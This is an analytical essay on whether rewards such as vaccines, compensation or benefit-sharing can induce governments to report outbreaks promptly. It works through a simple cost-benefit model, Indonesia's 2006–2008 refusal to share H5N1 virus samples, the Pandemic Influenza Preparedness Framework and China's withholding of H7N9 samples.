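# Benefit-sharing and assistance as inducements for timely international warning

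## Why a government might delay a warning, and what a reward can change

The state where a dangerous outbreak, industrial accident or AI failure begins often knows about it first. Other states want to hear early, while the event is still small enough to contain. But a state often loses by warning them, because buyers cancel orders, airlines stop flying, and foreign investigators ask for records. An inducement is any benefit, such as vaccines, money, rescue teams or compensation for lost trade, that others promise or give to get the warning sooner. Public health has a long record of such bargains, but it is an open question whether they could also work for AI emergencies, in which an AI system causes or threatens severe harm across borders.

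What a reward can change depends on what it is meant to encourage. A notification is a government's official notice to other states or an international body that a dangerous event has occurred. Sharing the samples or data behind that notice is a separate act, and a government may do one without the other. Both require that the government was able to detect the event and was willing to disclose it.

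South Africa quickly reported a new COVID-19 variant in November 2021, and travel restrictions followed within days. Scientists had found the heavily mutated variant in a sample from Botswana dated 11 November and in South African samples dated 14 to 16 November. South Africa reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 24 November. Two days later, WHO named the variant Omicron, and the European Union imposed travel restrictions while some 624 passengers were in the air between South Africa and the Netherlands. Israel barred all foreign nationals and put fifty African countries on its red list. Morocco closed its borders for two weeks. Within about a week of the report, more than fifty countries had imposed new restrictions.

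South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other states were punishing the country for its discovery, and said that "excellent science should be applauded and not punished". On 28 November President Cyril Ramaphosa called on governments to reopen their borders, saying the closures had no basis in science. The Dutch health ministry then found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. India announced vaccine shipments to affected African countries, and WHO sent a surge team. South Africa had reported the variant without being promised either, so the episode is no evidence that a reward was necessary. It matters more for its effect on what the next government will expect to happen if it reports a discovery.

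### The duty to report

South Africa was also doing what the law required. The International Health Regulations, WHO's binding rules on events that may become international health emergencies, have 197 states parties. A government must assess whether an event has a serious health impact, is unusual or unexpected, is likely to spread across borders, and is likely to lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two of these are true, it must notify WHO. The prospect of restrictions is therefore a legal ground for reporting, even though it is also the main reason not to report.

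States must be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours, and must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Officials may not complete that assessment until weeks after the first patient falls ill. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the notice goes out within 24 hours of assessment and after the health department has signed it off, so politics can enter at this stage too. The state must report the measures it has taken and then keep supplying information, including laboratory results, the source of the risk, and the numbers of cases and deaths. The Regulations don't require states to supply physical specimens, only to ease their transport, subject to national law.

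A state that stays silent faces no fine or loss of rights. One Health Trust (2011), a research organisation, stated that non-reporting carries no penalties and that warnings depend on nations' self-interest. The 2024 amendments did not change this. They created a committee on implementation, but the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) makes it "non-punitive" and consultative. A silent government does risk exposure. WHO may pick up reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them, and the government must then give a first reply within 24 hours. If it refuses to cooperate and the danger is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states.

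The Regulations offer little protection to a state that reports, and they do not compensate it for lost trade. Other governments may go beyond WHO's advice if they can give a health rationale, though WHO may ask them to reconsider. The promise of help is also weak. WHO must offer to collaborate, which may include mobilising foreign assistance. Under the 2024 amendments, which took effect in September 2025, WHO must also work to widen access to vaccines and medicines, but only once it has declared an international emergency. The amendments require other states to support this work "subject to applicable law and available resources". Eleven states, including the United States, rejected the amendments.

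### The decision as arithmetic

A few quantities are enough to describe the choice. Let T be the loss from other states' reaction, and p the chance that they find out anyway. S is the extra penalty for having concealed the event, H the harm at home that early help averts, and K the cost of whatever the state must reveal to receive the reward. B is the reward. A state that reports ends up with B + H − T − K. A state that keeps quiet faces an expected loss of p(T + S). Reporting is therefore the better choice when

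B > (1 − p)T − pS − H + K.

Suppose T = 100, p = 0.5, S = 20, H = 10 and K = 0, in any unit of money. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. On average, half the trade loss would come even without a report, so reporting adds a loss of 50. Subtracting 10 for the expected penalty and 10 for the value of early help leaves 30, which the reward must exceed. If claiming the reward means opening a laboratory or disclosing a secret at a cost of 40 (K = 40), the reward must exceed 70. If K stays at zero and p rises to 0.8, the threshold falls to 20 − 16 − 10 = −6, and the state gains by reporting even without a reward.

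With these figures, the break-even point is p = 0.75, and each increase of ten percentage points in the probability of exposure lowers the necessary reward by 12 units. Better outside monitoring can therefore replace much of the reward. If S is zero, which is closer to the position under the Regulations, the necessary reward rises from 30 to 40. K counts only when the state must provide the notice and the disclosure together. A state that can give notice alone and decline the reward will do so whenever notice alone benefits it, and designers of a scheme may want to allow this.

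T can be far larger than H. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) reports that Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity.

The arithmetic counts a loss next month the same as a loss today, but an official who expects to be out of office by then may give the later loss less weight. It also assumes that the state believes it will receive B.

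### Four kinds of inducement

The simplest inducement is a payment for the report itself, which adds directly to B. The payer needs to check only that the report is true. But a flat sum that would persuade a government with a small economy may have no effect on one with a large economy and more trade at stake.

Compensation covers the loss that follows a warning, and so offsets T. Unlike a flat payment, it can grow with the damage, but somebody has to measure the loss and decide how much of it the warning caused. Emergency help, such as vaccines, specialists or rescue equipment, raises H and is most valuable to a state that cannot cope alone. But it also tends to bring foreigners to the site, which raises K, and governments have refused help for that reason even when lives were at stake.

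The last kind is a standing share in benefits, such as a claim on part of the vaccines that companies develop from a country's viruses. Indonesia demanded something like this when it withheld its H5N1 bird flu viruses from 2006. Such a share depends on a continuing relationship rather than a single event. It counts toward B only to the extent that the country would lose it by staying silent. A country that will receive its doses whether or not it reports this month's outbreak has no added reason to report it. If the share is given in return for samples, it may get the country to share samples without affecting when it first reports an outbreak.

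At the moment of decision, none of the four affects a state that has not detected the event, because it has nothing to report, however large B is. Such a state needs laboratories, trained staff and money for testing, but these do not induce a government to report a finding it is withholding. The two failures look alike from outside because WHO hears late in both cases. *Concealing Disease*, a study of how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, tried to separate lack of capacity from unwillingness and found evidence that unwillingness played a part. According to the study, current policy works mainly on capacity.

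### Malani and Laxminarayan's model

A government that expects to lose by reporting an outbreak has little reason to look for one. The economists Anup Malani and Ramanan Laxminarayan modeled this link between reporting and detection. The players are a country that may suffer an outbreak, its trading partners as a group, and WHO. WHO first offers a subsidy for surveillance, and the country decides how much of its own money to add. If an outbreak then occurs and the country detects it, the country chooses whether to report it. After a report, WHO sends medical help, while the trading partners, acting separately, impose sanctions. The outbreak then either dies down or becomes an epidemic, and medical help makes an epidemic less likely.

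The results depend on several assumptions. The country considers only deaths among its own people. It can prove a positive test but not a negative one, since negative results are easy to fake. WHO has no power to punish. The game is played only once, so nobody builds a reputation.

In the basic version, the country reports if T is no greater than H = (e₀ − e₁)y, where e₀ is the chance of an epidemic without help, e₁ is the chance with help, and y is the loss of life at home. This is the inequality above with no reward, no penalty, no secrets to protect and no chance of discovery. Trading partners push T up because they ignore the harm their sanctions do to the reporting country, and the country undervalues reporting because it ignores deaths abroad.

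Trading partners often cut trade before any report, for fear that an outbreak has gone unnoticed or unmentioned. In 2005, for example, Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries as a precaution against bird flu. These early sanctions encourage reporting, because a country that is already losing trade has less left to lose. If buyers have already withheld 40 of a possible 100 in trade, a report costs only the other 60. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, the published version (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011), kept this finding and its implication that better tests may not lead to more disclosure. A more reliable test makes a report more alarming and silence more reassuring, which widens the difference in trade lost between reporting and staying silent. Rumours and press reports discourage disclosure less, since they also expose a silent country to suspicion.

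The model's results on assistance are discouraging at first sight. Expecting help makes a country more inclined to report, but WHO cannot use that help to influence the decision. The country knows beforehand that once it reports, WHO will send whatever amount then seems best. A promise of extra help is not credible, because WHO will already have the warning when the help is due. Subsidies for surveillance cannot sway the decision either, since the country has spent them before it decides whether to report. Heavier sanctions also lead WHO to send less help, because they already limit the spread abroad.

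Malani and Laxminarayan nevertheless conclude that more valuable medical help, and perhaps transfers to offset sanctions, would be useful. The two positions are consistent only if something binds the donors before the outbreak, such as a treaty or a fund that already has money in it. In a summary for general readers, *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (Resources, 2009), they also caution that, in a separate model, countries that can count on controlling an outbreak do less to prevent one.

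Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) tested this idea in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, using data on meningitis from 54 African countries. They studied two policy changes that gave countries opposite incentives to report. In 1988, after an outbreak in Mecca the year before, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated, and countries that reported cases risked closer scrutiny of their travellers. From 1996, a WHO-led group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show their cases had passed an epidemic threshold. The share of countries reporting any cases fell by about 5 percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend under the Saudi rule, and rose by about 6 points a year under the vaccine scheme. Reports of measles, which neither policy covered, showed no similar changes in trend.

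The details suggest that willingness explains the changes better than capacity does. The fall was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a history of large epidemics, and the later rise was also sharper there. Governments outside the belt could more plausibly claim to have no cases. But the vaccine scheme also introduced a standard method of reporting, and Laxminarayan and colleagues warn that such observational data cannot prove cause. Their measure also reveals little about timing, because it records only whether a country reported any cases in a given year. A government that waited two months to report an epidemic counts the same as one that reported it on the first day.

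## Indonesia's refusal to share H5N1 viruses, 2006 to 2008

The record of Indonesia's dispute with WHO over bird flu viruses shows one government's reasons in much more detail than the meningitis data, which cover dozens of countries. The dispute began when Indonesia stopped sending WHO samples of H5N1, a strain of bird flu. The strain rarely infected people, but by the end of 2007 it had killed 94 of the 116 Indonesians known to have caught it. The government wanted a share of the vaccines that companies made from such samples, and WHO could not get many Indonesian viruses without its consent.

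### The influenza network before 2007

WHO had run its Global Influenza Surveillance Network since 1952. National laboratories collected viruses from patients and sent them free of charge to WHO collaborating centres in Britain, the United States, Japan and Australia. Scientists there tracked how the viruses were changing and whether they resisted drugs, and WHO used the results to recommend strains for vaccines. Laboratories in the network also made candidate vaccine viruses, which are versions of a strain prepared for manufacturers to grow. Manufacturers received these without paying the country that had supplied the original virus.

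No treaty covered these exchanges. In *Indonesia's Decision to Withhold Influenza Virus Samples from the World Health Organization* (2007), the law professor David Fidler pointed out that the network had operated since the 1950s without reference to international law. A country that sent in a virus got no claim on the resulting vaccine, which was scarce. Garrett and Fidler's *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (2007) put the usual output of flu vaccine at 250 to 300 million doses a year, most of which went to people in developed countries. Thailand's representative told WHO's Executive Board in January 2007 that in a pandemic this would mean "they survive and we die".

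WHO's written guidance of March 2005 barred the reference laboratories from passing viruses outside their network without permission from the country of origin. The laboratories were also supposed to ask that country before publishing results. Indonesian officials later based much of their case on this guidance.

### How the sharing stopped

*Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (Sedyaningsih, Isfandari, Soendoro and colleagues, 2008) gives Indonesia's account. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, co-wrote it. According to a summary by CIDRAP News, an infectious-disease news service, in *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008), the government found its first human cases in July 2005 and at first sent all its samples to laboratories at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Hong Kong University. In April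 2006, foreign scientists began presenting analyses of Indonesian viruses at meetings without asking or informing Indonesia.

In May 2006 eight members of one family fell ill and seven died, which raised fears that the virus had begun to pass between people. Critics then accused Indonesia of releasing genetic data only to a small circle of researchers. The government responded by making the viruses' genetic sequences available to everyone through a public database. It also stopped sending samples abroad to confirm cases and left that to its own laboratories, but it still sent samples to the CDC for risk assessment and vaccine work.

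Late that year a journalist confirmed to officials that an Australian company planned a vaccine based on a virus Indonesia had given to the WHO network. Nobody had asked for Indonesia's permission. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of H5N1 samples without the supplying countries' consent.

Sources date the refusal differently because it came in steps. Shipments ended in December 2006, and Sedyaningsih and colleagues date the government's decision to January 2007. Some later histories also put Supari's public announcement in December, but CIDRAP News (2007), reporting during the dispute, placed it in February.

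### Repeated promises to resume

In February 2007 Indonesia also reached a tentative agreement with the US drug company Baxter. According to Raveché's *International public health diplomacy and the global surveillance of avian influenza*, Baxter would provide equipment and technical help to develop a vaccine, and Indonesia would supply up-to-date virus specimens. So the government did not object to companies using its viruses if it could set the terms.

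In a joint statement on 16 February, WHO supported the talks with companies and Indonesia agreed to resume sharing viruses. David Heymann, who led WHO's work on communicable diseases, hoped for samples within a week or two, but Supari said that sharing would begin only once a new system for access to vaccines was in place. CIDRAP News' *Indonesia wants legal pact on sharing H5N1 samples* (2007) reported that by mid-March she was demanding a "legally binding" guarantee.

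Officials from about 20 countries met in Jakarta on 26 and 27 March. Supari promised to send samples immediately, and news agencies reported that WHO would not pass viruses to companies without the source country's permission. But in its written statement, quoted in CIDRAP News' *WHO, Indonesia reach accord on virus sharing* (2007), WHO promised only that it would share them "after consultation with" the minister. A US embassy cable from April, in Scoop's *Cablegate*, reported that Indonesia had still not resumed sending samples.

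On 15 May Supari told the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, that shipments had restarted, this time to a centre in Tokyo. Between May and August WHO received only three specimens, none with live virus, according to WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples*. A senior ministry official denied sending unusable specimens.

The World Health Assembly adopted a resolution on 23 May that recognised states' sovereign right over their biological resources. Member states asked WHO's Director-General to set up an international stockpile of H5N1 vaccine and to propose ways of distributing pandemic vaccine fairly and at affordable prices. They also wanted standard terms for sharing viruses. None of this was binding (Fidler, 2008, *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*), and a follow-up meeting in Singapore in July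 ended without consensus.

In August Indonesia announced that it would keep withholding viruses until a formal system guaranteed access to vaccines, but in September it shared samples from two fatal cases in Bali. A larger meeting in Geneva in November also failed. Early in 2008 Indonesia sent WHO 12 samples. According to Raveché, it had first received assurances about its rights to any vaccine made from them. This is the dispute's clearest example of a promised benefit preceding a delivery of viruses.

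By May 2008 the Indonesian government was again refusing to send samples, according to Irwin (2010) in *Indonesia, H5N1, and Global Health Diplomacy*. It instead offered sequence data through a new database called GISAID, whose users agree to consult the contributor before they publish or make deals over intellectual property.

### Samples and case notices

For the first year and a half of its refusal, Indonesia withheld viruses but kept reporting human cases. WHO counted 41 cases and 36 deaths in Indonesia in 2007, although WHO laboratories received almost no Indonesian samples that year.

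The change in reporting came later, on 5 June 2008, when Supari said that the ministry would stop giving prompt notice of each human case and might publish the death toll only every six months. *Indonesia quits offering prompt notice of H5N1 cases* (CIDRAP News, 2008) quotes her as asking, "How does it help us to announce these deaths?" She also complained that announcements brought hurtful comments.

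It was unclear at first whether Supari meant to stop public announcements or notifications to WHO. Heymann said that she had promised to keep informing WHO, as the International Health Regulations require, and would stop only the public announcements. The Regulations oblige states to notify WHO of any human case of influenza caused by a new subtype, with no room for judgment.

Official notices nevertheless slowed. WHO had confirmed one boy's case within a week of his death on 23 April. On 19 June it announced that Indonesia had notified it of two more deaths, one five weeks earlier and the other 16 days earlier. An anonymous WHO official quoted in CIDRAP News' *Indonesia confirms 2 recent avian flu deaths* (2008) said the agency had known of recent cases unofficially and these two did not change its view of the risk. In September the ministry disclosed two deaths from July, one of which had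 occurred two months earlier. WHO's published count did not yet include them, according to CIDRAP News' *Indonesia confirms 2 H5N1 cases reported earlier* (2008), although WHO may have heard of them informally.

Supari's quoted reasons for the slower notices concerned avoiding the reaction to bad news, which is part of T in the earlier arithmetic, and not vaccines. A guaranteed vaccine supply might have persuaded Indonesia to share the viruses but left the ministry reluctant to announce deaths.

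### The legal dispute

Other governments had held back viruses before. China, for example, had gone almost a year without sharing H5N1 specimens with WHO, though it sent some bird flu samples in June 2007. Indonesia was the first to defend the practice by citing a treaty on nature conservation.

The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 gives each state the authority to decide who may use its genetic resources. A user needs the state's prior informed consent and must agree terms with it. These rules are the legal basis for access and benefit-sharing, an arrangement in which a provider gives access to biological material or data and receives a share of what others make from it. The Convention defines genetic material as any material of "plant, animal, microbial or other origin" that contains functional units of heredity. Indonesia argued that the Convention covered viruses collected on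 its territory, so nobody could use them without its consent.

Fidler thought this a misuse of the Convention. Its drafters wanted to stop companies from profiting from plants and animals that poorer countries had looked after. Indonesia had not nurtured H5N1, and everyone wanted to contain and eventually eradicate it. The Convention's parties had discussed bird flu as a threat to biodiversity. Rourke (2020), in *Restricting Access to Pathogen Samples and Epidemiological Data*, disagrees and holds that viruses are "unequivocally" genetic resources under the treaty, whether or not they should be. Rourke is more convincing on the treaty's wording, and Fidler on its purpose.

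The opposing case rested on the revised International Health Regulations. In May 2007 the US delegation argued that they obliged all states to share virus samples promptly and "without preconditions", and WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, took a similar position. On this view, a duty to help WHO assess a threat means little if a state can withhold the virus. States could still bargain over vaccines, since the duty would cover samples only for assessing risk. However, the revised Regulations took effect only on 15 June 2007, about six months after the shipments stopped. Until then Indonesia had at most a duty not to defeat the purpose of a treaty it had accepted.

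The text gives this reading little support. Article 6 refers to "public health information", and the only duty on specimens is to ease their transport. Negotiators considered a duty to hand over samples after a suspected deliberate release but left it out. Supporters of the US view cited a 2006 Assembly resolution that urged states to share "information and relevant biological materials", but that phrase distinguishes materials from information, and compliance was voluntary.

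Fidler concluded in 2007 that withholding samples would not violate the Regulations, but that a state would still have to report information obtained from the samples, such as genetic sequences. By 2008 he had set out the arguments for and against a duty to share samples, and suggested that this legal question might matter less than who physically held the viruses. Indonesia therefore had a stronger legal case for keeping its viruses than for delaying notices of cases.

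### Was fairness the whole motive?

Rourke traces the phrase "viral sovereignty" to two of Indonesia's critics, the US diplomat Richard Holbrooke and the journalist Laurie Garrett. Their *When Sovereignty Risks Global Health* (Project Syndicate, 2008) called it "dangerous and morally reprehensible" for a state to claim ownership of viruses that cross borders and could threaten everyone. The US health secretary, Mike Leavitt, accused Indonesia of wanting royalties. An adviser to Supari denied this in the Taipei Times (2008) and said the aim was affordable vaccines for developing countries, perhaps through bulk purchases or lower prices for poorer buyers.

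The two sides agreed on more than this language suggests. Garrett and Fidler had written in 2007 that both sides raised legitimate issues. They proposed a stockpile in Hong Kong of more than 500 million vaccine doses, which the G8 countries and large Asian economies would guarantee to buy. But Garrett would not accept a government holding up surveillance to get such a scheme.

Hameiri (2014) argues in *Avian influenza, 'viral sovereignty', and the politics of health security in Indonesia* that Supari used the sovereignty claim as a tool in a domestic political struggle, at a time when control over public health in Indonesia had fragmented and partly shifted away from the national level. He doubts that the dispute was mainly about defending sovereignty. More than 400 local districts ran their own health services, and foreign governments increasingly treated H5N1 as a security threat.

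Some of the government's conduct fits this account. In spring 2008 it barred a US Navy medical laboratory that had analysed samples in Jakarta for decades. Supari also alleged, implausibly, that the United States was using virus samples to develop biological weapons. Cheaper vaccine would not have settled either matter. The Baxter deal also fits, since it was meant to secure vaccine for Indonesia first.

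But domestic rivalry cannot explain why Thailand made the same complaint, or why 17 developing countries brought the Assembly a resolution on access to vaccines in May 2007. The policy also outlasted Supari. Her successor, Endang Rahayu Sedyaningsih, the lead author of the 2008 article, told reporters in October 2009 that Indonesia would not resume sharing until a global system existed (Taipei Times, 2009). The demand for fairer access was genuine and widely shared, but the ministry also wanted control over its viruses and the news about them.

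### What Indonesia gained and what surveillance lost

By the end of 2008 Indonesia had a resolution that recognised its sovereignty claim in general terms, and negotiations were under way that would lead to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. WHO had also begun to build a system for tracking where viruses went. Indonesia still had no guaranteed supply of pandemic vaccine and no binding agreement.

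Japan and the United States also gave $18 million to help six countries, including Indonesia, build their own vaccine production, an average of $3 million each. Raveché describes the grants as an incentive to resume sharing, but five other countries received them too, and Fidler notes that they did not change the stand-off.

Fidler thought the larger result was a precedent, because the resolution had shown that a government could force others to negotiate by withholding samples. After the Singapore talks, the health reporter Helen Branswell wrote that many feared other states would start to weigh what they might gain before helping to contain a new disease.

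The loss to surveillance is harder to measure. Indonesia's count of human cases rose from 81 in mid-February 2007 to 135 in June 2008. The recorded deliveries from those months are the three specimens without live virus, the samples from the two Bali patients and the batch of 12. Foreign laboratories therefore had little recent material to check for drug resistance, update diagnostic tests or choose vaccine strains for the country with the most deaths.

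Indonesian scientists filled part of the gap. The ministry kept the viruses in its own laboratory, and researchers at the nearby Eijkman Institute sequenced them, according to CTV News' *Indonesia to no longer announce bird flu deaths*. WHO staff and Indonesian officials still investigated cases together. But Irwin cautions that sequence data alone are of limited use in predicting how a virus will evolve. No H5N1 pandemic began during the dispute, so no pandemic deaths can be attributed to the withholding. If the virus had started to spread easily between people, WHO would have depended largely on Indonesia's laboratories to recognise the change.

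## The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework

The negotiations that followed Indonesia's refusal to share H5N1 viruses ended on 24 May 2011, when the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework (PIP Framework). Member states agreed to share viruses and benefits "on an equal footing". They adopted the framework as an Assembly resolution rather than a treaty, so most of its clauses use the word "should". Only its contracts with laboratories and companies are binding.

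The PIP Framework governs samples, not notifications, so a government earns nothing under it by reporting a new flu strain to WHO.

### From a patient to a vaccine maker

WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011) covers influenza viruses that have infected a human and whose haemagglutinin, a surface protein, differs from those of seasonal strains in a way that suggests the virus could cause a pandemic. If a farmer catches a bird flu virus of this kind, the Framework covers the throat swab a hospital takes, virus grown from the swab, genetic material extracted from that virus, and candidate vaccine viruses that WHO's network makes from it. It does not cover seasonal flu or any other pathogen.

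The swab goes to a National Influenza Centre, a laboratory that the government designates and WHO recognises. The centre runs the first tests and should ship the specimen or virus within a week to a WHO collaborating centre or reference laboratory of the government's choice. It should do this for all cases, but only "as feasible".

The first standard material transfer agreement (SMTA1) governs this shipment and every later one inside WHO's network. A laboratory accepts SMTA1 when it accepts WHO's terms of reference, so nobody has to negotiate during an outbreak. The sender consents in advance to other network laboratories using the virus, and to outsiders using it if they have a contract with WHO. Neither sender nor recipient should seek intellectual property rights over the material. The recipient must try to involve scientists from the country of origin in its research, and must credit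 them when it publishes. These terms address Indonesia's complaints about patents and about foreign scientists who presented its viruses without asking. An online register records where each virus goes.

The collaborating centre analyses the virus and may turn it into a candidate vaccine virus. A company that receives one must conclude the second agreement, SMTA2, with WHO. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs chooses at least two of these commitments:

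- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line;
- reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices;
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatment courses;
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices;
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries at affordable royalties;
- license it royalty-free to those manufacturers or to WHO.

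WHO can negotiate the 10% figure within a range of 5 to 20%. A company that made 200 million doses and chose the first two options at 10% each would donate 20 million and sell WHO another 20 million. Makers of other products, such as diagnostic kits, choose one commitment from a separate list. Universities and research institutes need only consider contributing. According to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, 29 of the 76 that had signed still offered a contribution, usually training.

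### Money and contracts

Companies that use WHO's network also pay an annual partnership contribution, whether or not a pandemic occurs. Member states set the total at half the network's running costs, which were about $56.5 million in 2010. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* gives the annual total as $28 million. According to Wageningen University & Research, 70% is for strengthening preparedness in countries where it is weak, and 30% is reserved for the next pandemic. WHO also uses part of the money to run the PIP Framework's secretariat. By the end of 2017, companies had paid $142 million, of which $79 million went to preparedness, according to IP-Watch (2018).

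The total has since reached $350 million, and WHO has supported 86 countries. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* also reports that the secured share of future pandemic vaccine production is about 11% and that there are more than 100 SMTA2s. Most signatories are universities and research institutes. In February 2026 WHO had 19 contracts with manufacturers, after signing eight in 2025, and estimated its claim on future production at more than 900 million vaccine doses, up from about 350 million in October 2016. If the dose count and the 11% rest on the same estimate, WHO is assuming a total output of roughly eight billion doses.

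Rourke (2019) argues in *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient* that the contracts secure access to viruses more firmly than they secure benefits. The order of events supports this, because a government's consent takes effect when its laboratory ships the virus, while a company may receive the virus first, with a notice that it must sign an SMTA2, and negotiate afterwards. By October 2016, more than five years after adoption, WHO had signed with only four vaccine manufacturers, and no company had agreed to transfer technology.

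WHO could refuse to supply a company that will not sign. But WHO's *Review of the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2017), by eight independent experts, warned that this could harm public health, since the company might be needed to make vaccine. Carrying out the threat would defeat WHO's own purpose, which makes it weak for much the same reason as WHO's promises of help in Malani and Laxminarayan's model. A signed contract binds the company but not the government of the country where its factory is. The reviewers wanted governments with vaccine factories to commit to letting WHO's doses leave the country. No influenza pandemic has begun since 2011, so neither companies nor governments have had to deliver.

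### Did samples arrive sooner?

*Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* (2026) calls the PIP Framework the "first and only functioning global access and benefit sharing system for public health". The Framework brings in money and signed contracts, but the evidence that it speeds up virus sharing is much weaker.

WHO's reviewers found that sharing rose after 2011, peaked at 370 viruses with pandemic potential in the twelve months to July 2013, and then fell. In the twelve months to July 2015, the collaborating centres characterised 123 such viruses, all from Bangladesh, Canada, China, Egypt and the United States. The register recorded 156 outgoing shipments from WHO's specialist laboratories in that period, 71% fewer than a year earlier. In the following year, it recorded that the collaborating centres shared 84 viruses. These numbers measure different steps and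 do not form a single series, but the reviewers called the decline "worrying".

The review contains no count from before 2011. Indonesia's few deliveries during its dispute with WHO are a poor baseline, because its government was deliberately withholding viruses. The 2009 influenza pandemic is a better comparison. According to *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines*, laboratories that prepare vaccine viruses received the pandemic strain within days of its arrival at WHO's centres. So the network could pass on a virus quickly without benefit-sharing contracts, at least once a pandemic threatened everyone. Those few days do not include the time the virus took to reach the centres from the first patients.

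Even a full set of earlier counts would be weak evidence. The peak year included the first human outbreak of H7N9, another bird flu strain, and more infections produce more viruses to send. Viruses shared per confirmed case would be a fairer measure. The PIP Framework's advisory group found that between 2011 and 2016 some countries shared far fewer viruses than they had confirmed cases. National centres also often failed to enter their shipments in the register, so part of the apparent fall may be due to poor record-keeping. The figures count viruses and shipments rather than days, so they cannot show how often laboratories met the one-week standard. Since 2015 the partnership contribution has paid the full cost of a fund for shipping samples. It also pays for laboratory training. If samples did arrive sooner, cheaper shipping and better laboratories could explain it just as well as the promise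 of vaccines could.

Interviewees gave the reviewers several reasons for the decline. Some national centres thought that publishing sequence data removed the need to send the virus. Others read "as feasible" loosely, or needed export permits from ministries other than health. Some governments feared losing control over their viruses. A larger promise of vaccine might ease that fear, but it would not remove the need for export permits.

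### China and the H7N9 samples

China's conduct over H7N9 changed while the PIP Framework stayed the same. When the first people fell ill in 2013, Chinese scientists at the WHO collaborating centre in Beijing immediately released the virus's genetic sequences. Other laboratories used them to make and test candidate vaccine viruses within a few weeks, according to *GISAID*, an article on the database that held the sequences.

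*China Has Withheld Samples of a Dangerous Flu Virus* (Baumgaertner, 2018) reported in August 2018 that China had kept H7N9 samples from the United States for more than a year despite persistent requests. The US National Security Council and WHO confirmed that the CDC was still waiting, according to Fierce Pharma's *China has withheld samples of deadly avian influenza strain from U.S. researchers*. Poultry World's *China ‘withholding’ H7N9 virus sample* (2018) reported that Britain had also asked for a sample and received none, and that the reason given was "safety considerations". The strain had killed about 40% of the people known to have caught it. It had not begun to spread easily between people, but China had reported 766 human cases in 2016 and 2017, according to Live Science. As in Indonesia in 2007, other countries knew about the cases but could not get virus samples.

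The promise of vaccine offered China little, because China has its own manufacturers and the PIP Framework gives priority to developing countries that cannot make or obtain their own. China also had manufacturers in 2013, however, when it shared samples quickly, so this explains why the inducement was weak but not why China's behaviour changed. Fierce Pharma suggested that China might have withheld the samples because of its trade war with the United States, but by Baumgaertner's dating the withholding began before the two countries started raising tariffs on each other in 2018.

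The rules may also have given China a way to claim that it had complied. A government chooses which WHO collaborating centre receives its viruses, and China has one in Beijing. WHO's reviewers had already found that countries with both a national centre and a collaborating centre were unsure whether sharing between the two was enough. If it was, China could meet the wording of the duty without sending any samples abroad. A state in this position would need either a different inducement, one that it cannot produce itself, or a rule requiring it to send viruses abroad.

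### Benefits by need or by contribution

The PIP Framework allocates vaccines and drugs by public health risk and need, giving priority to developing countries, particularly those with confirmed cases and no production of their own. A country that sent its viruses within a week has no better claim than an equally needy country that sent none.

Allocation by need nearly removes the vaccines from B, the reward in the earlier arithmetic. Suppose a country's doses would be worth 1,000 in a pandemic, and its government puts the chance of one during its term at 5%. If the country would lose a fraction f of its doses by withholding viruses, the inducement to share them would be 0.05 × 1,000 × f, or 50f. Under allocation by need, f is close to zero, so the inducement stays close to zero even if WHO secures twice as many doses.

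The defence of not allocating vaccines by contribution is that outbreaks do not always happen where vaccines are most needed. Canada, China and the United States were among the five countries whose viruses the collaborating centres characterised in 2014 and 2015. Allocation by contribution would have moved them ahead of poor countries that had no human cases to sample. It would also punish a population for its health ministry's decision not to share viruses, and leave people unprotected in a country where the virus was spreading. This defence is convincing for vaccines but doesn't apply to money, because a cash payment for prompt shipment would take no doses from anyone. The PIP Framework covers shipping costs but contains no such payment.

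### Vaccines only in a pandemic

The vaccine commitments in SMTA2 contracts take effect only when a pandemic begins. Indonesia's H5N1 deaths did not occur during a pandemic, so the contracts would have given the country no vaccine, though it could have received laboratory support from the partnership contribution.

The 2011 text included something closer to an early reward. WHO was to build a stockpile of 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine, with 50 million for affected countries to help contain the first outbreaks. A government with a confirmed outbreak could have hoped for doses before the virus spread worldwide. In November 2013 WHO's vaccine advisers recommended against creating the stockpile, partly because the contracts already gave WHO access to vaccine as companies produced it. There are also good practical reasons for that choice, since companies cannot make a well-matched vaccine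 before they know the strain, and doses stored for years may protect poorly against the virus that arrives.

The partnership contribution, which defenders also cite, pays for laboratories and training every year. But a government can keep its new equipment whether or not it ships a particular sample.

### Sequence data outside the contracts

A company can download and use a virus's genetic sequence without signing an SMTA2 or owing WHO any doses. Member states left sequence data out of the definition of covered materials in 2011, although they agreed that network laboratories should share such data quickly. *Navigating the policy landscape*, a 2026 review of national rules on pathogens, also describes this separation between sequence data and physical materials. The separation is becoming more important because developers can make some newer vaccines without the physical virus.

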